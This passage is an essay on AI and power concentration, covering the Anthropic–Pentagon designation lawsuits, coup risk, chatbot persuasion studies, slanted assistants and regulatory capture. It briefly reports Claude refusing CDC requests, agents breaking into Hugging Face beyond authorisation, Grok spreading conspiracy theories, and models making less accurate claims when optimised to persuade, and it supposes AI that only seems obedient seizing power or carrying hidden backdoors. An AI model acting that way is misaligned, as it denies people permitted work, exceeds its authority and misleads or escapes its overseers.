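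On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Several agencies began blocking Claude the same day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

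Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the government acted under two laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
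| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Effect | Blocks the broader designation and related measures | Lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to its models once the department was using them, and the government had largely abandoned the argument by the time Lin ruled. The government's behaviour was also hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation,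 Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond, though she accepted that the department could choose its AI supplier.

The appeals court applied a broader definition, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that this includes training a model to decline certain tasks, even without bad intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of restrictions already in the model, which would not require Anthropic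 to interfere with Claude remotely. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court also found that the department had skipped mandatory steps before the exclusion, but that this had done no harm.

After the California ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law was still in force, so his statement was less defiant of the judge than it sounds.

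On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

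### A check on the state, or a company overruling it

Anthropic's supporters can see the company as acting as a conscientious official would. It told the government which work it would not support, explained why and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government responded with penalties that went far beyond ending a contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the decision lets the department make contractors choose between accepting its demands and being labelled a national security threat, MeriTalk reports. She thought Congress had passed the law to deal with dangers such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

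The opposing view is that voters elected the president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. A general who cannot know whether a system will work in battle has a real problem, even if the supplier means well. Michael also testified that Anthropic had expected the department to phone it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits.

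The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage terms. An unnamed executive had asked about Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. On this record, Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for two purposes, which does not amount to directing the armed forces. The appeals court gave more weight to uncertainty about what the model would do. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. According to the California record, one such case occurred in 2025, when Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

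Both views have some merit, partly because they concern different powers. If a company declines to supply a service, the government can look elsewhere, but a company whose models already ran the army would have much more power over the government, whether or not it used that power well. The memo's warning about a "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors closely resembles the second danger in Forethought's list. Lin found nothing to support it in Anthropic's case, but a government that depended on one developer could reasonably worry about it.

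One soldier's refusal can stop a plot that needs 500 people, but one AI company's refusal won't stop a government that can use another adequate supplier. If four companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. Hegseth made much the same point when he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Competition between AI companies therefore limits each company's power but also makes it easier for a government to get round a refusal.

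The other companies may have limits of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the department has accepted similar limits from Anthropic's rival, though the wording and enforcement could differ a good deal. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department "safety theater".

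A few chief executives may not be as good a check on a ruler as thousands of soldiers. Soldiers come from every part of society, and a ruler has to persuade many of them. To overcome a company's objections, a ruler might only need to replace its chief executive or seriously threaten its business. Congress could decide which uses of AI are lawful so that the decision isn't left to Amodei or Hegseth.

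### How likely a seizure of power is

Coups have been extremely rare in established democracies. Forethought argues that every past coup needed human supporters, so this record may be a poor guide to a world in which AI could do their work. This is a fair reason not to treat the record as conclusive. But established democracies may also have few coups because people there accept election results and ambitious politicians have safer ways to gain power, and AI would not necessarily change either of these.

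Even a large increase in the risk of a coup might leave it fairly small in any one country if it started very low. Suppose the chance of a successful coup in an established democracy is 1 in 2,000 per year. Across 30 such countries, the expected number of coups over 20 years would be 0.3. If AI made coups ten times as likely, the expected number would be three, although the annual risk in each country would still be only 0.5 per cent. Three coups in rich democracies would be a historic disaster, especially if one happened in the country with the best AI. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good way of estimating how much AI would multiply the risk.

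Armed forces may also be slow to hand weapons over to machines. They test equipment for years, and officers have good reason to distrust a system that could fire on their own troops. Davidson and his co-authors agree that militaries will be cautious but expect competition with rival countries to push them into moving too fast. They add that plotters might need only part of the armed forces, or could start with AI in the civilian government.

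The Pentagon's recent behaviour gives this reply some support. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause and promised "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism". This shows that political leaders can be impatient with restrictions, but not that the department has deployed autonomous weapons without proper testing. Its demand for predictable systems in the Anthropic case could give it a reason to go slowly.

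A would-be ruler's opponents would also have AI. Courts, legislatures, state governments and newspapers could use it to detect a plot or organise against one. Forethought accepts that the danger is considerably greater if one project is far ahead of the rest, but thinks it would remain serious even with several equally capable companies, because company leaders or senior officials could still exploit their positions. That reply is persuasive about the loyalty of AI inside a government, since a rival company's model would not stop a president's own systems from obeying him. It is weaker about the danger from exclusive access, which shrinks as more people get access.

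Whether other institutions have good AI may depend on who buys it. A legislature that gets its AI through the executive branch relies on the branch it is supposed to oversee. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government. The agency is part of the executive branch, and when Trump issued his order in February, it immediately suspended access to Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for federal agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not report that Congress or the courts lost access.

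Finally, AI might be too unreliable to trust with a conspiracy. A human accomplice who misunderstands an order may ask what it means, whereas a faulty AI system could expose the plan or turn on its owner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing things OpenAI had never authorised, which would worry anyone who needed total obedience. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with systems that are obviously out of control. The danger is greater if the systems only seem obedient. A coup might then succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the plotters. That risk would deter a well-informed plotter, but an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

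## Control over what voters and legislators know

Voters can punish a ruler for abusing power only if they find out about the abuse, and a legislature cannot hold hearings on a surveillance programme it has never heard of. Both need sources of information that the people they are judging do not control. If most people came to rely on a few AI assistants for news and political advice, the companies that run them, or a government that pressured those companies, could influence what the public knows without silencing anyone.

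The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 why independent judgment matters. Suppose 1,001 voters must decide whether a minister lied, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all repeat the answer of one AI assistant that is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority will also be right only 55 per cent of the time. Five equally popular assistants that make independent mistakes would raise this only to about 59 per cent.

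Real voters are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to one another, and a good AI assistant would be right far more than 55 per cent of the time. But when it was wrong, all the voters who relied on it would make the same mistake, and a dishonest supplier could choose which subject it misled them about.

### Less reporting and more secrecy

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, Jackson and Woolley (2025) worry about damage to institutions that builds up over years or decades. They expect AI to increase inequality, weaken communication between politicians and the public, and take income from the news organisations that hold officials to account. They do not think any of this is inevitable, because governments and companies can still choose how to use the technology.

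The essay's Portuguese edition, *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (2026), explains how publishers lose income to AI. They earn money when people visit their websites or subscribe, but a reader who gets an answer from an AI summary may never visit the site that published the reporting. Chegg, an education company, has sued Google on these grounds. The New York Times has sued OpenAI for training models on its articles, and many observers expect OpenAI to pay for access eventually. Local newspapers have much less bargaining power. If a town's last reporter stops attending council meetings, an AI assistant will have no reporting on them to summarise. But social media had been taking publishers' income for years before chatbots appeared, and Jackson and Woolley do not estimate how much of the decline is due to AI.

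Politicians also need to know what the public thinks. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts created by telecommunications companies, and another third came from one computer science student. Generative AI makes this kind of deception easier to expand and refine. Jackson and Woolley also report predictions that pollsters will use AI to guess the views of people who do not answer surveys, so legislators might be responding to a model's estimate of what voters think.

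Even accurate polling would not replace discussion. When researchers gathered about 500 American voters to discuss contested issues such as health care and immigration, the voters' opinions moved closer together and they became less hostile to the other party.

Secrecy about what AI can do is a separate problem, because the public may be debating out-of-date systems if developers keep their best models private. The 80,000 Hours profile describes an invented scenario in which a company called Apex supplies a government council with AI advisers that subtly favour Apex. Outsiders have only weaker models, which cannot detect the bias. Keeping the best model private could therefore hide bias in its advice as well as its abilities.

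### How well AI persuades people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. It gathered 76,977 responses from UK adults across three experiments. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions almost 12 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a control group. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

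Models were most persuasive when they supplied more facts and evidence. Those told to focus on information were 27 per cent more persuasive than those simply told to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A related study in *Nature* tested chatbots that argued for election candidates and found that they swayed voters in three countries, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and chatbots supporting Harris did the reverse. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) puts the American effect at nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation.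 Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effect may not carry over to real campaigns.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor personal tailoring clearly improved on a generic message. In the UK experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, but tailoring again made little difference.

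In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy issues, were paid to prepare and could win bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

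AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, so they could leave a conversation feeling well informed after hearing much that was untrue.

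In the last experiment, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effects had disappeared.

| Outcome | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up |
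|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Shift in opinion after talking to a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Extra donation from talking to AI instead of a canvasser | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence after about 4.5 months, too small to distinguish from zero |

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, not votes. A 12-point shift in opinion does not mean that 12 per cent of people would vote differently, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 on the scale is still opposed. But 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Campaigns would also struggle to get undecided voters to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length of these conversations, without being paid. The small effect that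 remained months later came from very few conversations, and nobody yet knows whether years of regular use would increase it.

### Assistants with a political slant

An AI assistant already has the attention of people who use it for advice. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 299 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans. Each participant used a randomly assigned liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and was not told that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four public services, then discussed their choices with the assistant.

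Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. In a second task, on obscure political topics, slanted assistants moved opinions in some comparisons but not others. On the topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral assistant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so an assistant can influence opinion without anyone planning it.

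These are large changes, but the budget was imaginary, and the researchers had told the assistants to be strongly partisan and measured the results immediately. People who noticed the bias changed about as much as those who did not. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of warnings, because people who notice bias may differ from others in other ways.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether warning people about a chatbot's bias makes it less persuasive. They had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of the warning, which included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from the other party,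 reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, so most of the effect remained. Because ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists, the result also suggests that a politician could use accusations of bias to discredit an assistant that was giving good information.

Jackson and Woolley give two examples of chatbots' political answers going wrong. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and later produced many antisemitic posts. xAI blamed the first episode on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. We can't tell whether Musk wanted either result, but the case shows that a small change inside one company can alter the political answers millions of people receive. China's DeepSeek refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which is a clearer case of a model's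 answers serving those in power.

Companies with no political aims of their own may still give in to government pressure. Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke" models in the federal government. A government that is a large customer could make one supplier change its models' answers much more easily than it could persuade thousands of editors.

### When concentration makes persuasion more dangerous

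Persuasive AI does not concentrate power if everyone can use it. Opposing campaigns could both use it, and a small charity could make its case almost as well as a large company. The leading developers may not have much of an advantage either. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. By choosing the most promising of several replies, they raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on a laptop.

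Owning the most popular assistant is a greater advantage than having the most persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) observe that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A supplier can also decide which positions its models will argue for. Two rival campaigns with equal access to the same assistant could still face an unfair contest if it writes strong arguments for one and gives the other excuses for not helping.

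Competition between AI companies could protect an election even if every assistant was biased. Suppose 40 per cent of voters get political advice from AI assistants, and a slanted assistant changes the votes of 2 in every 100 people who use it. If one company supplies all the assistants, 0.8 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin between them by 1.6 points. If a second company has a quarter of the users and an equal slant the other way, the margin changes by only 0.8 points. If the two companies have equal numbers of users, it doesn't change at all. The 2 per cent figure is invented, since no experiment has measured it.

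Competition between AI assistants would protect public knowledge less well if people chose the assistant that agrees with them, as many already do with television news, because nobody's mistakes would then get corrected. Competition helps more if journalists and rival companies compare the assistants' answers and publicise the differences. People are also most likely to discover a slant this way, because a user who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

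Rival companies' models may also share a bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite early research that finds a left-wing slant in AI models' writing about American politics, and switching between companies won't help if their models share that slant. Bias from a shared commercial interest would be harder to avoid. In the scenario from 80,000 Hours, the president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox. Most people ask an assistant made by one of the two companies about it, and both assistants argue that the merger is good for the country. AI companies' campaign spending showed that they disagree about regulation, but users might need advice from outside the industry about a tax or break-up that threatened all of the companies.

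### What AI did in elections, and what it can teach voters

More than a hundred countries held elections in 2024, and campaigns and propagandists used AI for fake news sites, automated calls and videos of dead leaders endorsing candidates. Jackson and Woolley report that by January 2025 it was hard to say whether any of this had mattered, though many experts had expected AI-generated lies to be widespread. Jackson and Woolley point out that the internet was already full of misleading material, and that it takes little technical skill to persuade people of things they already believe.

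This is a good reason to doubt predictions that the next election will be lost to deepfakes. It is less relevant to assistants that people choose to consult, as hundreds of millions now do each week. A small influence spread across many conversations would also be very hard to detect in election results. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, criticizes writers on AI and democracy for concentrating on manipulated information and neglecting changes in the underlying balance of power. The criticism is fair for deepfakes, but control of the main source of political advice would itself change that balance.

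AI can also make people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and others that found talking to AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Unlike a printed voter guide, an assistant can explain a policy in dozens of languages and answer follow-up questions. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* presents a toolkit meant to use these strengths in primaries, with instructions to limit invented facts and ideological bias.

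AI may also help people disagree more constructively. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, without either changing their views on policy.

Easier political participation also carries risks. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* argues that AI could help citizens draft laws and gather support for referendums, but that more frequent votes might leave less time for deliberation. Legislators' staff face a similar trade-off. An aide with two days to read a 900-page bill could ask an AI assistant which clauses change existing law, then check those clauses in the text. An aide who skipped the check would be relying on the AI supplier's account of the bill, even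 if the bill regulated that supplier.

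## Whether regulators prefer an industry of few firms

Some critics of AI regulation think governments will accept, or even encourage, an industry of a few large firms because it is easier to supervise. This argument combines three claims: that few firms are easier to regulate, that regulators therefore want few firms, and that regulation leaves few firms in business. Any of these can be true without the others. Regulators may find a few firms easier to supervise without wanting fewer firms, and a rule can drive small companies out of a market even if the officials who wrote it wanted them to stay.

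### The case for a small industry

Suppose a team of ten specialists needs six weeks to test a new AI model, so it can test about eight a year. Five developers that each release four models a year would need three teams. Fifty would need 25 teams, or 250 specialists, and AI companies pay such specialists far more than governments do. aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models. At that scale, officials can examine models case by case. If hundreds of developers could build dangerous systems, officials would have to write general rules and check a sample of companies, as tax authorities do.

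A small industry has other advantages for officials. In an emergency, a minister could get the head of every frontier developer on one call. Large companies can afford security staff and outside audits. They also have assets to lose if a court finds them liable, whereas a start-up that caused $1 billion of damage would go bankrupt.

Competition can also make developers less careful, since a company that spends two more months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Korinek and Vipra warn that attempts to make the AI market more competitive "may squarely collide" with efforts to make AI safe. Open-weight models, for instance, give the leading companies more competition, but nobody can recall the weights if a model turns out to be dangerous. Korinek and Vipra think governments may have to give up some competition if AI comes to pose serious risks. In 2024 they considered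 existing models quite safe for most purposes, so their warning was about later systems.

The research group AI Impacts favours few firms at each stage of production, but not one firm that owns every stage. Its *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical industry in which one company makes the chips, another makes the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains the basic models and a fifth refines them. None has a direct competitor, so none is racing. Each also depends on the others, so any of the five could slow development if it became alarmed. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of being cautious enough to do that, the chance that at least one would is about 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if a single company controlled every stage.

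Antitrust authorities usually object more to mergers between competitors than to mergers between a supplier and its customer. AI Impacts thinks this makes sense for most products but would reverse it for one that might endanger humanity. However, a company that nobody could replace might threaten to stop work to get more money, as well as for safety, and five monopolists, each controlling one stage of production, could find it profitable to cooperate. The actual industry is also very different, since several rivals train frontier models and Google works at nearly every stage.

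An industry of few firms is harder to regulate in some ways, partly because regulators learn by comparing companies. If the only developer claims that a safety test takes six months, officials can't easily tell whether it is exaggerating. With five developers, they might find one that does the test in two months. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Andrei Shleifer, 1985) shows how a regulator can use the costs of similar firms to set prices for each of them. The method fails if the firms coordinate their answers, which is easier when there are few of them. Officials may also hesitate to shut down an unsafe system if hospitals and the army have no other supplier.

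Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This is plausible for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. The incentive gives much less protection to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer for the agents that broke into its systems.

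### What capture could cost

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes, had allowed no new major airline since it was created in 1938. An industry can offer a regulator information, political support and future jobs, while customers, as Olson argued, have little reason to organise.

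A simple model with invented numbers shows how a regulator could prefer fewer firms than is good for the public. Suppose an industry has N firms of equal size. Monitoring costs 2 per firm, and capture costs 50/N in total, because firms find it harder to act together when there are more of them. The total cost to the public is then 2N + 50/N.

| Firms | Cost of monitoring | Cost of capture | Total |
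|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The public does best with five firms. A regulator concerned only with its monitoring budget would prefer a single firm, even though the total cost to the public would be more than twice as high.

The best number of firms depends on the inputs. It would be two if capture cost only 8/N, ten if better testing tools reduced the cost of monitoring to 0.5 per firm, and three if each extra firm added 3 to the original costs by making the race more dangerous.

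Regulators could measure the work of monitoring by recording how many staff hours each developer takes and how much of that work they can reuse for the next one. Capture is much harder to measure. Researchers would need to find decisions on which an industry and the public wanted different things, then compare how often the industry won when it had few firms and when it had many. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often allege capture on thin evidence, and want proof that an industry pushed policy away from the public interest, because a company can benefit from a rule that is good for everyone. The model's capture term could also be wrong about how influence depends on the number of firms, since twenty firms with a strong trade association might have more influence than three that can't agree.

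The history of the American telephone industry suggests that a monopoly can be very hard to regulate. In the early twentieth century AT&T, which headed the Bell telephone system, accepted regulation as an alternative to competition, and in 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if regulators approved them. The Federal Communications Commission took over national supervision in 1934. It knew which company to watch, and the company could easily afford to comply.

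AT&T provided a reliable service, and more than 90 per cent of American households had a telephone by 1980. But the FCC protected it from even trivial competition. In 1955 the commission upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear a call. An appeals court overturned the decision the next year. When Judge Harold Greene approved the company's break-up in 1982, he cited testimony from two former heads of the FCC office responsible for AT&T. They said the commission had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively.

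Their testimony is good evidence that having only one firm to watch doesn't make a regulator strong. The FCC also had decades to learn, because telephone technology changed more slowly than AI does. But capture need not be permanent. In 1978, for example, Congress removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over air routes, although most large airlines had opposed the change.

### What officials said and did

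The best-known evidence that officials want few AI firms comes from the investor Marc Andreessen. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about "alarming" meetings with the Biden administration that spring. According to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said that officials planned to have a few large AI companies under complete government control, and that they told him not to bother with start-ups because they would not let start-ups succeed. He gave the journalist Bari Weiss a similar account the next month. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes his recollection that officials expected "two or three big companies", which they would protect from competition and "wrap" in a "government cocoon".

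Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had given a milder account in July 2024, when they explained on a podcast why they supported Donald Trump. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, which is very hostile to both men, quotes Horowitz as saying that the White House believed start-ups would not be important and only a few companies could field big models. That was a common prediction about the market in 2024. If officials had told the two investors that they would ban start-ups, the podcast was an obvious place to say so. The two men may have chosen not to mention it, or Andreessen may later have remembered a pessimistic forecast as a threat.

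When Weiss asked Sam Altman about the claim, he said he didn't think it was true, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he had met with administration officials and other companies but had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry one out. His account covers only the meetings he attended, which may not have been the ones Andreessen described. TechCrunch (2024) noted that nobody outside Andreessen's meetings knew whom he had met or how the others would remember the conversation. No minutes or recordings appear to have become public since.

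Both men had interests at stake. Andreessen's firm makes its money from start-ups, and he had given at least $4.5 million to committees supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. But he also sat on Meta's board, and his firm had invested in xAI, so some of his investments might have gained from the scheme he condemned. OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the protected companies, which gave Altman a reason to deny that such a scheme existed.

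The Biden administration's public actions don't match the plan Andreessen described. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. Developers that passed this threshold had to file reports but didn't need permission to continue. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes how critics nonetheless treated the figure as a limit on development. The order also told agencies to promote competition in AI and help small businesses get access to computing. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Officials might have described a different policy in private, but on this record Andreessen's account is weak evidence of what government policy was. Trump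 revoked the order in January 2025, before it was clear how it would have developed.

The Trump administration later went further in controlling models than Biden had. In its executive order of 2 June 2026, it said it did not intend to create compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI then appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework"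 for frontier models but didn't publish it.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. It thought the informal system was worse than formal licensing because companies could hardly dispute a decision that left no record. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote about an earlier draft of the order that, without settled rules, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case. A company with good contacts in Washington can cope with that much better than a start-up can.

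Even so, these events don't show that officials wanted few firms. The restrictions applied to two of the leading developers and gave their competitors an opportunity. A simpler explanation is that officials feared what the newest models could do and dealt with the companies that had built them.

A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened a separate, industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI might pose to consumers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The commission then sent two companies legal demands for information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations. In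 2024 the agency studied whether partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies were harming competition. Since the FTC is responsible for both consumer protection and competition, it would have to weigh any convenience of regulating a small industry against its duty to keep markets open.

### Whether rules drive out small developers

A fixed cost hurts small companies most. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $40 million loses a quarter of it, while a company with $20 billion loses 0.05 per cent. Korinek and Vipra think the risk management and documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires could therefore burden smaller developers most. They think the law could also help smaller developers, because it makes companies disclose more about their models' abilities and limits, so newcomers can learn from established companies.

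Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, offers some evidence that a rule can favour large firms even when lawmakers want to restrain them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for EU users. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

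AI laws try to avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

| Law | Computation used in training | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations | No threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the fullest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |

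If a rule applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, a compliance cost of $10 million can't exceed 2 per cent of revenue. Altman has said that safety rules should affect only companies at the frontier, "OpenAI and a small handful of others", and that disadvantaging smaller efforts would be a real mistake. A company that wanted to burden its challengers would normally ask for a lower threshold. Platformer observed in 2023 that some challengers were also asking for government intervention, which is hard to explain if all safety rules protect incumbents.

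But thresholds can misclassify developers. A developer that uses a tenth of a computation threshold today and triples its computation every year will cross it in just over two years, even if its models are far behind the leaders' by then. A revenue threshold can miss a dangerous developer, because a company could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model without having any sales. Under California's law, that company would have to report serious incidents but would be exempt from some of the planning duties that apply to larger companies.

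For companies that do cross the threshold, paperwork is unlikely to decide who survives. If staying at the frontier costs $5 billion a year, spending $50 million on compliance adds 1 per cent. Waiting for permission could matter much more. The best model has recently kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so a developer could lose its whole lead if an official took three months to approve a release. A newcomer without other products to sell would find that especially hard to survive. Disclosure laws therefore threaten competition much less than licensing does, whether formal or informal.

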